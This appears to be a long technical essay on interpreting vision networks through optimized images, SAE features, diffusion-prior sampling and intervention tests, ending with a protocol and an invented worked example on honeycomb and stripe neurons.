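Another, simpler cause may be the sign of the activations. If the classifier's last step is a weighted sum, as it usually is, the contribution reduces to $s_j = w_{cj}u_j$, where $w_{cj}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to class $c$. A ResNet's final activations come after a ReLU and cannot be negative, so a positive contribution requires a positive weight, and raising the neuron's activation raises the class score. A transformer's final activations can be negative, so a neuron with an activation of −3 and a weight of −2 contributes +6 and may enter the top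 six. The objective then maximizes its activation, which lowers the class score. If the activation reaches +5, the contribution becomes −10.

SAE features avoid this if the selected entries are mostly positive, as in the usual design. Part of the jump from 0.11 to 0.99 could therefore come from the signs rather than better-separated features. One could test this by repeating the ViT run on neurons and pushing each neuron in the direction of its original sign. If agreement stayed low, mixed features would be the better explanation.

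### What agreement with the class leaves open

The test's design partly explains the high agreement of 0.92. The six units are the ones that raised the class score most, so in a ResNet an image that activates them should raise it again. The test can still fail, for example if the same units support another class even more.

Agreement also doesn't show that all six units fired, since one or two may supply most of a plain sum. This is a particular concern for SAE features. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an SAE on the last layer of a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten classes, and found that a single feature was often strongly tied to a single class. Weakening the classifier's weights according to the "church" feature reduced its accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on other classes. The same kind of edit worked on a vision transformer. On a dataset with 100 classes, more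 features were shared between classes, so features may be even less closely tied to single classes in TEXTER's networks, which distinguish a thousand.

If one such feature is among the six, it could be enough to produce the class by itself. The right baseline is to optimize the top feature alone. If that reached, say, 0.97 on the ViT, the other five would account for almost none of the agreement. Even if all six were necessary, their effects might simply add up. Whether the features interact is a separate question that needs its own reliability tests.

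People may also be unable to interpret an image that the network classifies correctly. *VITAL* describes MACO's class images as repetitive and hard to interpret, for both a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer. TEXTER deals with the repetition by cropping six patches from each image and averaging their similarities to each phrase. For a photograph of a bee-eater, both transformers' images still led to phrases about pairs of birds, such as "mating display". The TEXTER paper takes this as a sign that transformers use relations and context, but the repetition may also have contributed, because an image that repeats its subject contains several birds.

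The phrase scores don't show whether the images are right. TEXTER's phrases matched its own optimized images better than the older method's phrases did, as expected, since TEXTER chooses phrases to match those images. But the older method's phrases matched the original photographs better on all five networks. A more independent test finds the region that a phrase describes, gradually reveals or deletes it, and tracks the class score. TEXTER did best on this test for every network, though its margin for the ViT was small (0.405 when revealing regions, against 0.390 for the older method and 0.384 for random phrases).

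### Sampling natural images instead of seeking a maximum

Where MACO seeks one extreme image, Zhou and colleagues sample from a whole distribution. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of image $x$ among natural images, and let $s(x)$ be the activation of one SAE feature. They want a distribution $q$ whose average activation reaches a chosen level while $q$ stays as close to $p$ as possible. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over images drawn from $q$. The solution is

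$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called exponential tilting. At $\beta = 0$, $q$ is just the distribution of natural images, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to images that excite the feature.

Suppose 90 per cent of images have an activation of 0, 9 per cent have 1, and 1 per cent have 3. With $\beta = 1$, their shares of the total weight become 67, 18 and 15 per cent. With $\beta = 2$, they become 16, 12 and 72 per cent. Every image keeps some weight, whereas looking only at a feature's top photographs excludes all images below a cutoff.

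Taking the logarithm shows the relation to gradient ascent:

$$\nabla \log q(x) = \nabla \log p(x) + \beta\,\nabla s(x)$$

The first term pulls the image toward natural images, and the second is the usual gradient of the activation. Zhou and colleagues estimate the first term with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image by removing the noise in many steps. At each step, their sampler, EnergyDPS, predicts the finished image, computes the feature's activation on that prediction, and adds a small adjustment in the direction of the activation's gradient. This only approximates the tilted distribution, because the exact adjustment requires a quantity that nobody can compute directly.

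The tests of EnergyDPS used a convolutional version of DINOv3, a newer DINO network. The dictionary model was a transcoder, a close variant of an SAE, with 64 active features at each position. The tests compared EnergyDPS on 100 random features with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the prompt of a text-to-image model until its pictures activate the feature. QualiCLIP and NRQM scored picture quality automatically. Four people also rated from 1 to 4 how clearly four images of a feature showed a common concept, without knowing which method had made them.

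| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 96 |

The human ratings here are averages of the four people's separate means. The paper's own summary gives 1.9, 2.0 and 2.9. Picture quality is weak evidence, since a diffusion model makes attractive pictures of almost anything. The ratings are more relevant, and all four people preferred EnergyDPS, though its lead over MACO was 0.13 points for one person and 2.55 for another.

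Zhou and colleagues used the same sampler to compare neurons with SAE features. They made four images for each of 100 random neurons and 100 random features, and had GPT-5.4 rate the images on the same scale. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90. Only 28 per cent of the neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74 per cent of the features. This was a small pilot with one automated rater, but the gap is too large to be sampling error.

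The difference is larger for random pairs, because both units have to be readable. At these rates, both would be readable in about 8 per cent of neuron pairs ($0.28^2$) and 55 per cent of SAE pairs. Nobody picks pairs entirely at random, though, and some networks may have clearer neurons, as the CLIP sample of Goh and colleagues suggests.

### Two features in one distribution

Tilting extends naturally to a second feature. Multiplying by one exponential factor for each feature gives

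$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta_1 s_1(x)}\,e^{\beta_2 s_2(x)} = p(x)\,e^{\beta_1 s_1(x) + \beta_2 s_2(x)}$$

The weighted sum of two activations is therefore, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more likely an image becomes relative to natural images. The two $\beta$s serve as the weights in a joint objective. The only change to the sampler would be to add both gradients at each step.

Zhou and colleagues derive the formula for two scores, but they tested it only with one SAE feature plus an outside score, either the image's match to a text prompt or its closeness to a reference photograph. Applying it to two SAE features is therefore an inference. With a prompt describing a great white shark, the match rose from 4.2 to 40.8 across four samples and the content of the pictures changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning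 that a second score can take over what a visualization shows. For a pair of features, high activations on both don't guarantee that a viewer will see both features in the image.

The formula also controls averages over samples, not individual images. Suppose two features occur independently in natural images, each either present or absent, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are set so that each appears in half of the samples. Tilting leaves them independent, so both appear together in only a quarter of the samples. If the features never occur together, about half the samples can show the first and half the second, and both averages still match their targets. One therefore has to record both activations for every sample, as for a joint image made by gradient ascent.

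EnergyDPS has a safeguard that might help. When a feature's activation exceeds a preset cap, the sampler stops pushing it until it falls below the cap. If each feature had its own cap, the sampler would stop pushing the stronger one but keep pushing the weaker one. The samples would no longer follow the formula exactly, but one feature would be less likely to dominate the other.

### What a strong image prior gains and hides

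A distribution of natural images used in this way is called a prior. It clearly helps with combinations that photographs contain, such as a bird on a table, because it suppresses speckle and repetition, and several samples show the different ways the two features occur together. It causes difficulty with combinations that photographs lack, which are often the reason for making a combined image.

For example, Hamblin and colleagues imagined an elephant made of broccoli. Suppose one natural image in a thousand shows an elephant, one in a thousand shows broccoli, one in a million shows an elephant beside broccoli, and one in a billion shows an elephant made of broccoli. Each feature has an activation of 1 when its object is present and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of each kind of image after tilting, with the same $\beta$ for both features.

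| $\beta$ | Neither | Only one | Side by side | Elephant made of broccoli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 5 | 76% | 23% | 1.7% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 8% | 91% | 0.09% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | 0.06% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

Raising $\beta$ makes the two features appear together, but images with them side by side stay a thousand times more common than blends. Both kinds of image have the same total activation, so tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the prior alone determines the ratio between them. A viewer might conclude that the network keeps elephants and broccoli apart, although it responds equally to both arrangements.

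The blend can overcome its lower $p(x)$ if it excites the features more. If each activation is 1.5 instead of 1, the total rises from 2 to 3. At $\beta = 10$, that multiplies the blend's probability by about 22,000, making it about 22 times as common as the side-by-side image. But if $p(x)$ is exactly zero, no value of $\beta$ can produce the image. A trained diffusion model rarely assigns an image a probability of exactly zero, but its estimates are least reliable for images unlike anything in its training set.

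In practice, the sampler moves away from its prior. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues compared guided and unguided samples using KID, a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images. KID was 0.3 between two unguided sets, 30 for guided samples with a mean activation of 6, and 65 for those with a mean activation of 16. Changing the prior from an ImageNet diffusion model to one trained only on faces lowered the QualiCLIP score from 0.58 to 0.48. The researchers acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

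If the network's own activations confirm a sampled blend, it is therefore good evidence that the two features can occur together, because it appeared even though the prior works against it. The absence of a blend is very weak evidence about the network. For pairs that rarely appear in the same photograph, it is better to start with a search that constrains the image less, such as one using the Fourier parameterization.

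A feature's activation level also affects what it contributes. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, samples with low activation showed green courts with white lines, and samples with high activation showed a tennis ball. Combining this feature with a second one could give a court or a ball, depending on $\beta$.

### How well people can read SAE features

The case for combining SAE features depends on each one having a single, recognizable meaning. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this for three kinds of SAE on three networks and three image collections. They cut each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had a model caption every square. A language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used that explanation to predict the activations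 on ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The SAEs reproduced the networks' activations well, explaining 89 to 99 per cent of the variance, but the explanation scores were much lower, with averages from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations. TopK SAEs did worst, averaging about 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the oldest design and 0.35 for Matching Pursuit, which activates far fewer features at a time. Both TEXTER and Zhou and colleagues use TopK selection. TEXTER's features are hardly sparse, because its dictionary has eight times as many entries as the layer has neurons and it keeps a tenth of them, so the number of active features is 80 per cent of the number of neurons.

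A low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. The captions leave out a lot of visual detail, and a texture can be easy to see but hard to put into words. In a survey with 16 participants, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Scrambling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the score isn't just noise. Other common measures of SAE quality didn't track the score closely, and mostly didn't track each other. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that two features are suitable for combining.

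Chiaburu and colleagues report the coherence of each dictionary, a measure of how similar its directions are, where 1 means that two entries point the same way. It was above 0.74 for every TopK and Matching Pursuit SAE and reached 1 in several. Two features with different indices may therefore be near-duplicates, and adding them would count the same thing twice. Computing the cosine between $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ before combining them is a quick way to check for this.

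Two different features can also be mistaken for the same one. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows that features can have nearly identical top photographs but different meanings, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. To tell such features apart, Gu and colleagues change a photograph's patch vectors along one feature's direction and use a trained decoder to turn the result into an image. They tested this by having an evaluator model predict which of two new photographs would activate a feature more, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For DINOv3 features on a bird dataset, the evaluator's accuracy was 66 per cent when given only top photographs, 73 per cent when also given photographs with low activations, and 75 per cent when given the edited images as well.

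Gu and colleagues also combined many SAE features in one image. The decoder can't use the class token, so to raise a class-token feature they looked for the patch features that most affect it. They then added those features' directions, each weighted by its effect on the target:

$$\mathbf{v}_p = \sum_{k} q_{pk}\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

Here $q_{pk}$ is the rate at which the target rises when the vector of patch $p$ moves along $\mathbf{d}_k$. With more than 32 patch features, this method changed the target more selectively than following the raw gradient, which soon ruined the image. When the image was decoded and run through the network again, the target had moved in the intended direction 87.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for single patch features.

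This is evidence that SAE features can work together as parts of a larger feature. It doesn't show that any two of them can be strong at once, because the method measures the target and not each component. The 64.4 per cent figure is also a reason for caution when combining just two patch features in this way, since each may fail to appear for reasons unrelated to the other, including decoder errors.

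### Which unit to choose

For a convolutional network, neurons are a sensible first choice if photographs suggest one clear meaning for each of them. They need no extra training because they are already part of the network, and in TEXTER's test they preserved the class better than sparse-autoencoder features did. Neurons are also the right unit for questions about the neurons themselves, such as whether inhibition keeps the responses of two grating detectors distinct. A sparse autoencoder would split that inhibition among several features and leave some of it in the reconstruction error.

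SAE features are the better choice for the final layer of a transformer, and for neurons with several unrelated meanings. The features' labels need checking first, against photographs that activate the features weakly and moderately as well as those that activate them most. If a combined image still contains something unexpected, regenerating it with features from a second, separately trained SAE would help show whether the unexpected content comes from the network or from the first SAE.

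## Testing whether a combined image shows a real interaction

Whichever units one combines, it is tempting to take an image that contains both features as proof that the network connects them. People use such images to support three different claims:

- **Possibility.** Some image can make both features fire strongly.
- **Co-occurrence.** The features fire together in ordinary photographs more often than chance would predict.
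- **Joint computation.** Later parts of the network use both features to produce an output.

Each claim can be true when the others are false. An elephant made of broccoli might excite detectors for both, although hardly any photograph does. Detectors for grass and sky fire together in many landscapes, but that doesn't show that any later neuron needs both. Two features can also feed the same later neuron even if they rarely appear in the same photograph, as with the InceptionV1 unit that computes something like "cat or car".

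One image is enough to show that a combination of two activations is possible, provided both were recorded. Failing to find such an image is much weaker evidence that the combination is impossible, even with a method like Hamblin and colleagues', which targets the ratio of activations directly.

Co-occurrence requires photographs and a count. If A fires in $n_A$ of $N$ photographs, B in $n_B$, and both in $n_{AB}$, the ratio

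$$\frac{N\,n_{AB}}{n_A\,n_B}$$

is about 1 when the two are independent and higher when they tend to occur together. The count needs a large collection, because individual neurons are often relevant to few images. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measured how much each neuron affects CLIP's output by way of later layers, and found a significant effect for less than 2 per cent of images. Two independent neurons that each matter in 2 per cent of photographs would both matter in about 20 out of 50,000, but probably in none out of 1,000. An optimized image adds nothing to this count.

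Evidence for joint computation has to come from inside the network, from its weights or from experiments that change its activations.

### When two effects add and when they interact

Even joint computation can mean two things. A later neuron may treat A and B as separate pieces of evidence and add them up, or it may respond to the combination in a way that neither feature explains alone. To tell these apart, one can measure some output $S$ four times: with both features active, with only A, with only B, and with neither. The interaction is

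$$I = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0$$

If $I$ is zero, the effects add. A positive value means that the two features together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that the effects overlap or that one feature weakens the other's effect.

Suppose a later neuron computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The neuron outputs 0.5 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so $I = 0.5$. Just before the ReLU, the values are 0.5 with both features, −0.5 with either one alone and −1.5 with neither, so $I = 0$. A weighted sum cannot show an interaction between its inputs, so one has to measure the output after a nonlinear step.

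Measuring a probability can lead to the opposite mistake, which is finding an interaction where the effects only add. If a two-way classifier's raw score is −4 with neither feature, −2 with either one and 0 with both, the effects add exactly. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, which give an interaction of 0.28. This interaction comes entirely from converting scores into probabilities, so raw class scores are the safer choice.

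### CLIP's sums of emotion neurons

Goh and colleagues found an example of joint computation in CLIP without needing a combined image. English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, and they wanted to know how the image half of the model represents the other emotions. They found that it combines neurons. "Jealous" is roughly success plus grumpy, "bored" is relaxed plus grumpy, and "intimate" is a soft smile plus a heart, minus sick.

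These sums come from the way CLIP scores an image against a caption. Let $\mathbf{x}$ hold the activations of the neurons in the last convolutional layer and $\mathbf{t}$ the numbers that represent the caption. If one ignores where things are in the image, the score is approximately

$$\frac{\mathbf{x}^{T} W\,\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}$$

for some fixed matrix $W$. For a given caption, $W\mathbf{t}$ is a list with one weight per image neuron, and each weight says how much that neuron counts toward the caption. Goh and colleagues computed this list for several phrasings of each emotion word, such as "I am feeling jealous". They then used a sparse classifier, which keeps as few neurons as possible, to find the ones that best distinguish each emotion from the others. Finally, they removed by hand the neurons that respond to pairs of letters.

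The formula is an approximation, so they also tested it on the model. They took the top neuron in each sum, artificially raised its activation while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up. This test is much better evidence than a picture because it measures how changing the neuron affects the output. An image optimized for the success and grumpy neurons might show a scowling face beside a trophy, but it wouldn't show that the two neurons count toward "jealous".

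The test covered only the top neuron of each sum, so it doesn't show what happens when two neurons rise together. In the formula's numerator their contributions just add. That can still produce something new, as these invented scores illustrate:

| Word | Success neuron raised | Grumpy neuron raised | Both raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Jealous | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Angry | 0 | 5 | 5 |

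"Jealous" has the highest score only when both neurons are active, although every score in the last column is the sum of the two before it. The pair can therefore change which word fits best without interacting in the strict sense.

Dividing by the length of $\mathbf{x}$ can make two neurons seem to interfere with each other when they don't. Suppose that the success neuron has a weight of 0.6 and the grumpy neuron 0.4, that the other activations have a combined length of 10 and contribute nothing to the word, and that the caption has length 1. Raising each neuron to 10 gives scores of 0.42 and 0.28 separately and 0.58 together, so $I$ is −0.13. Any two neurons with positive weights would give a negative value for the same reason. Measuring only the numerator avoids the problem.

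Even when the weights show that CLIP computes a sum, that sum can reflect an accident of the training data. The sum for "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012, and the sum for "accepted" includes one for LGBT symbols. Goh and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations in the training captions produced some of these links.

### Networks altered to produce false images

An optimized image alone can be misleading about what a single unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that a unit's optimized image had nothing to do with the photographs it responds to.

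Their first method adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. A separate classifier $E$ looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. Three new units then compute

$$B = \operatorname{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \operatorname{ReLU}(F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. Let $k$ be 100, and suppose a photograph of a feather gives $F = 30$ and $D = 8$. Since $E = 1$, $B$ is zero and $C$ is 30, so $A$ behaves exactly like the feather unit. During optimization $E = 0$, which forces $C$ to zero and makes $A$ equal to $D$. The ascent therefore draws a donut, even though $A$ ignores donuts in photographs.

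The classifier's task is easy because an image that starts as noise looks unlike a photograph at every stage. It correctly classified 99.49 per cent of images it had not seen before, including half-finished ones. It did just as well when Geirhos and colleagues switched off all the random shifts and rotations. Adding such circuits to every unit of the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

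The second method, which needs no classifier, adds a silent unit to each unit in a layer. The silent unit's bias is so negative that photographs never activate it. Optimization drives activations far beyond the range that photographs produce, so the silent unit activates and determines the image. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units in the layer had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

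A joint image from this second network would be badly misleading, because one picture strongly activates every unit and any two units would therefore seem highly compatible. Testing random pairs would reveal the problem, since they would all look equally compatible, but logging both activations would not.

Few people studying a network need to worry that somebody has tampered with it, but the altered networks prove that a unit's optimized image can be completely unrelated to its response to photographs. How closely the two are related in ordinary networks is a separate, empirical question.

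### How ordinary networks process optimized images

Geirhos and colleagues investigated this in an unaltered InceptionV1. If an optimized image of a cat shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons along the way as a photograph of a cat does. They chose ten classes at random, made ten optimized images for each, and recorded the activations in every layer. They then computed the rank correlation $r$ between the activations for an optimized image and those for photographs of the same class, and placed it on a scale set by photographs:

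$$s = \frac{r_{\text{optimized}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ compares two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ compares two photographs of different classes. An $s$ of 1 means that the network processes the optimized image as it would another photograph of the class, and 0 means that it processes the image as it would a photograph of a different class. $s$ was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

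Geirhos and colleagues tested whether optimized images do badly just because they are unusual inputs. They used two other image collections, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still activated much more similar neurons than the optimized images did, except in the last few layers.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference because the correlation depends on where each feature appears as well as on which features appear. The largest layer, for example, has 802,816 values, from 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions. Photographs tend to have one object near the middle, while an optimized image often repeats its subject all over. Averaging each channel over the image before computing $r$ would show how much of the gap is due to layout. The study also covered only last-layer units, but most joint images use neurons from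 the middle of a network.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what a viewer can reliably predict from optimized images. The theorem assumes the viewer has more information than any real visualization provides: the exact images with the highest and lowest activations, and both activation values. The viewer must then predict the activation for every other image. Always guessing the midpoint of the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no other way of guessing can guarantee a smaller error if the viewer knows only that the function is a neural network, even a trained one.

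Two functions of one pixel can have the same visualizations but give different outputs for the same input. Let $f(x) = x$ for brightness between 0 and 1, and let a second function $f'$ stay at zero until $x = 0.99$ and then climb steeply to 1. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so their visualizations are the same. At $x = 0.99$ the first gives 0.99 and the second gives 0, so any prediction based on the visualizations will be off by at least 0.495 for one of them. Knowing that the function is monotonic or piecewise linear doesn't help, because both functions are. Perfect prediction is possible for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input, but neither resembles a unit in an image network.

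The theorem is a worst-case result that measures error on the worst image and requires only one troublesome alternative function for each function. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly produce, but they do not establish how often it does. The theorem also assumes that the viewer has no other evidence, such as responses to photographs at many levels of activation.

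A joint image that strongly activates both neurons shows that a single image can do so, whatever the neurons do on other images. The theorem doesn't affect that conclusion, but it rules out a guarantee about other images. That guarantee would be needed to infer co-occurrence or the network's ordinary behaviour from the joint image.

### The brain model's response to an optimized face

Bladon and Bent's May 2026 study of TRIBE v2, a model of brain activity, also found a gap between optimized images and photographs. They optimized images for seven areas of the cortex. Their image for the face area produced a predicted response about four times as large as a photograph of a face did. A line drawing of a face produced about half the response of the photograph.

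The ratio of about four to one is rough because it compares the best of five runs with a single photograph. A photograph selected for its strong response would probably narrow the gap. Nobody showed the image to a person in a scanner, so the result describes the model and not the brain. Still, the result suggests that much of the image's score comes from something other than looking like a face.

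A version optimized in colour scored 0.343, almost the same as the grayscale one, but had a fine tinted texture over the face. Bladon and Bent think the optimizer used the freedom of colour to add patterns that excite the model without making the image more face-like. The highest-scoring run also didn't produce the clearest face, so the score and the appearance don't reliably predict each other.

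The image optimized for the visual area V3 produced a stronger prediction in the neighbouring area V4 (0.251) than in V3 itself (0.179), even though the objective penalized average activity in the rest of the cortex. Bladon and Bent had added this penalty because maximizing one area alone tended to activate many. If an image optimized for V3 and V4 together produced high values in both, that would be little evidence of an interaction, since the image for V3 alone already does so.

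### How far optimization can establish a cause

The best reply to these objections is the original argument of *Feature Visualization*, that optimization separates what causes a neuron to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. Photographs can't easily show whether a neuron responds to dogs' eyes or to their whole faces, because the two nearly always appear together. If an image optimized to activate the neuron is full of eyes but has no faces, the neuron is responding to the eyes.

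This is a good argument, and hard to dispute for a single image. An ascent is in effect a long series of experiments on the input, each changing the pixels in the direction that should increase the response. The argument also works for pairs. If stripes and honeycomb always appear together in photographs of beehives, an image of stripes without honeycomb that strongly excites the stripe neuron shows that the neuron doesn't need the honeycomb.

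A joint image can at best show what causes neurons A and B to fire. It can't show that a later layer uses them together, because that depends on what their firing causes. Gradient ascent changes the pixels and measures A and B, without ever changing A and B to measure the effect on the rest of the network.

The cause an optimized image identifies may also apply only at extreme activations. *Curve Detectors* treats causality as one claim among several, and relies on other evidence to show that the neurons respond to curves in general (generality) and have no important second function (purity). For generality, it uses drawn curves of many orientations and sizes, some of which excited a neuron by as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Unlike an optimized image, a drawing has no hidden texture. Optimized images are only one of seven kinds of evidence that Olah and colleagues list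 for these neurons. The strongest is a set of weights they wrote by hand from their understanding of the circuit, which largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour.

People may also fail to see the cause even when the image contains it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with units from InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit and then two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. They were right 68 per cent of the time with optimized images as references, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other kinds of reference, and 60 per cent with no references. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The optimized images helped only a little, and about as much as photographs did, which is surprising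 if their advantage is that they isolate causes.

Optimized images did worse in a larger experiment. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly, for units from nine networks. Photographs were more helpful references than optimized images for all nine. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by choosing less extreme photographs to compare, and accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance. Both experiments measure what people learn from the images, so they don't refute the causal argument, but they suggest that a viewer's interpretation of a joint image, which mixes the causes of two activations, needs independent confirmation.

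### A protocol for a pair of features

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. The following steps start with the image and end with evidence that doesn't depend on it.

1. **State the claim first.** Name the output that the two features are supposed to affect together, such as a class score or a neuron in a later layer. With thousands of outputs to choose from, one can always find some that seem to show an interaction.
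2. **Log both activations.** Report each neuron's activation on the finished joint image as a percentage of its solo maximum, and also measure each neuron on the other's solo image.
3. **Repeat the joint run.** Use at least five random seeds and two image parameterizations, with new solo maxima for each parameterization. Zhou and colleagues warn that hand-designed constraints on the image can introduce their own biases, and a result that survives a change of constraints is less likely to be one of them. Optimize each image separately, since sharing parts between images can make them look related.
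4. **Compare with random pairs.** Take about thirty pairs from the same layer with similar solo maxima and treat them identically. (For a faceted image, the equivalent is to try the probe on unrelated neurons and to shuffle its weights.)
5. **Compare with photographs.** Count how often both features fire, and note the highest activations that photographs produce. Then compute $s$ for the joint image, using photographs that excite both features in place of photographs of the same class.
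6. **Intervene on the network.** In photographs where both features fire, replace A's activation with its average over the dataset, then B's, then both. In photographs where neither fires, raise them instead, to levels that photographs actually reach. Compute $I$ each time, and do the same for the random pairs.

The last step uses averages instead of zeros because zero can be an unusual value. For example, a neuron measured before its ReLU may average well below zero, so setting it to zero would partly switch it on. In the same step, removing a feature shows whether the network relies on it in real photographs, and adding one shows whether it is enough to change the output.

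### An invented pair worked through to a verdict

In this invented example, a researcher adds the objectives of two neurons in a middle layer of a classifier, one for honeycomb and one for black and yellow stripes. The resulting image shows furry striped shapes among hexagons. The researcher claims that the network combines the two features to recognize bees, so the output to measure is the raw score of the "bee" class.

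The honeycomb neuron's solo image brings the stripe neuron to only 8 per cent of its maximum, and the stripe neuron's solo image brings the honeycomb neuron to 3 per cent, so neither image strongly excites both. In the table, "weaker activation" is the lower of the two neurons' percentages in a joint image, given as the median over five seeds. A neuron "fires" on the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that excite it most.

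| Measurement | Honeycomb and stripes | 30 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker activation, Fourier | 62% | median 44%; 3 pairs above 62% |
| Weaker activation, MACO | 50% | median 36%; 4 pairs above 50% |
| Photographs in which both fire | 140 | median 22; highest 75 |
| Interaction, features removed | 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.5 |
| Interaction, features added | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.4 |

The joint image shows that one image can activate both neurons together, since each exceeds half its solo maximum with one parameterization and reaches half with the other. But a few random pairs do even better, so this isn't evidence of a special relation between honeycomb and stripes.

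The photographs give a clearer result. The two neurons fire together in 140 of them, far more than any random pair does, whereas independent neurons would do so in about 20. Most of the 140 show beehives. However, no photograph activates either neuron above 30 per cent of its solo maximum, and in the early layers $s$ is only 0.1 for the joint image. The joint image therefore produces its high activations through paths in the network that photographs of beehives mostly don't use, so the researcher can't treat it as a typical input.

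The interventions produce these average scores for "bee":

| Photographs | Both active | Stripes only | Honeycomb only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire, features removed | 9.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Neither fires, features added | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

In the first row, removing honeycomb lowers the score by 1.2 and removing stripes lowers it by 3.0. Replacing randomly chosen neurons changes it by 0.3 at most, so the network uses both features as evidence for a bee. The interaction is $9.0 - 7.8 - 6.0 + 4.9 = 0.1$, well within the range for random pairs, and the second row gives the same value. If the score had depended on the combination, either feature alone would have raised it only slightly. For example, scores of 5.2 for stripes only and 5.1 for honeycomb only would have given an interaction of 3.6.

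The two features can fire together and often do in photographs. Both contribute to the "bee" output, but each contributes about as much without the other. The researcher should therefore report them as separate evidence for a bee and withdraw the suggestion that the network detects their combination. A different output, such as a "beehive" class, could still depend on the combination, but testing that would require separate interventions.
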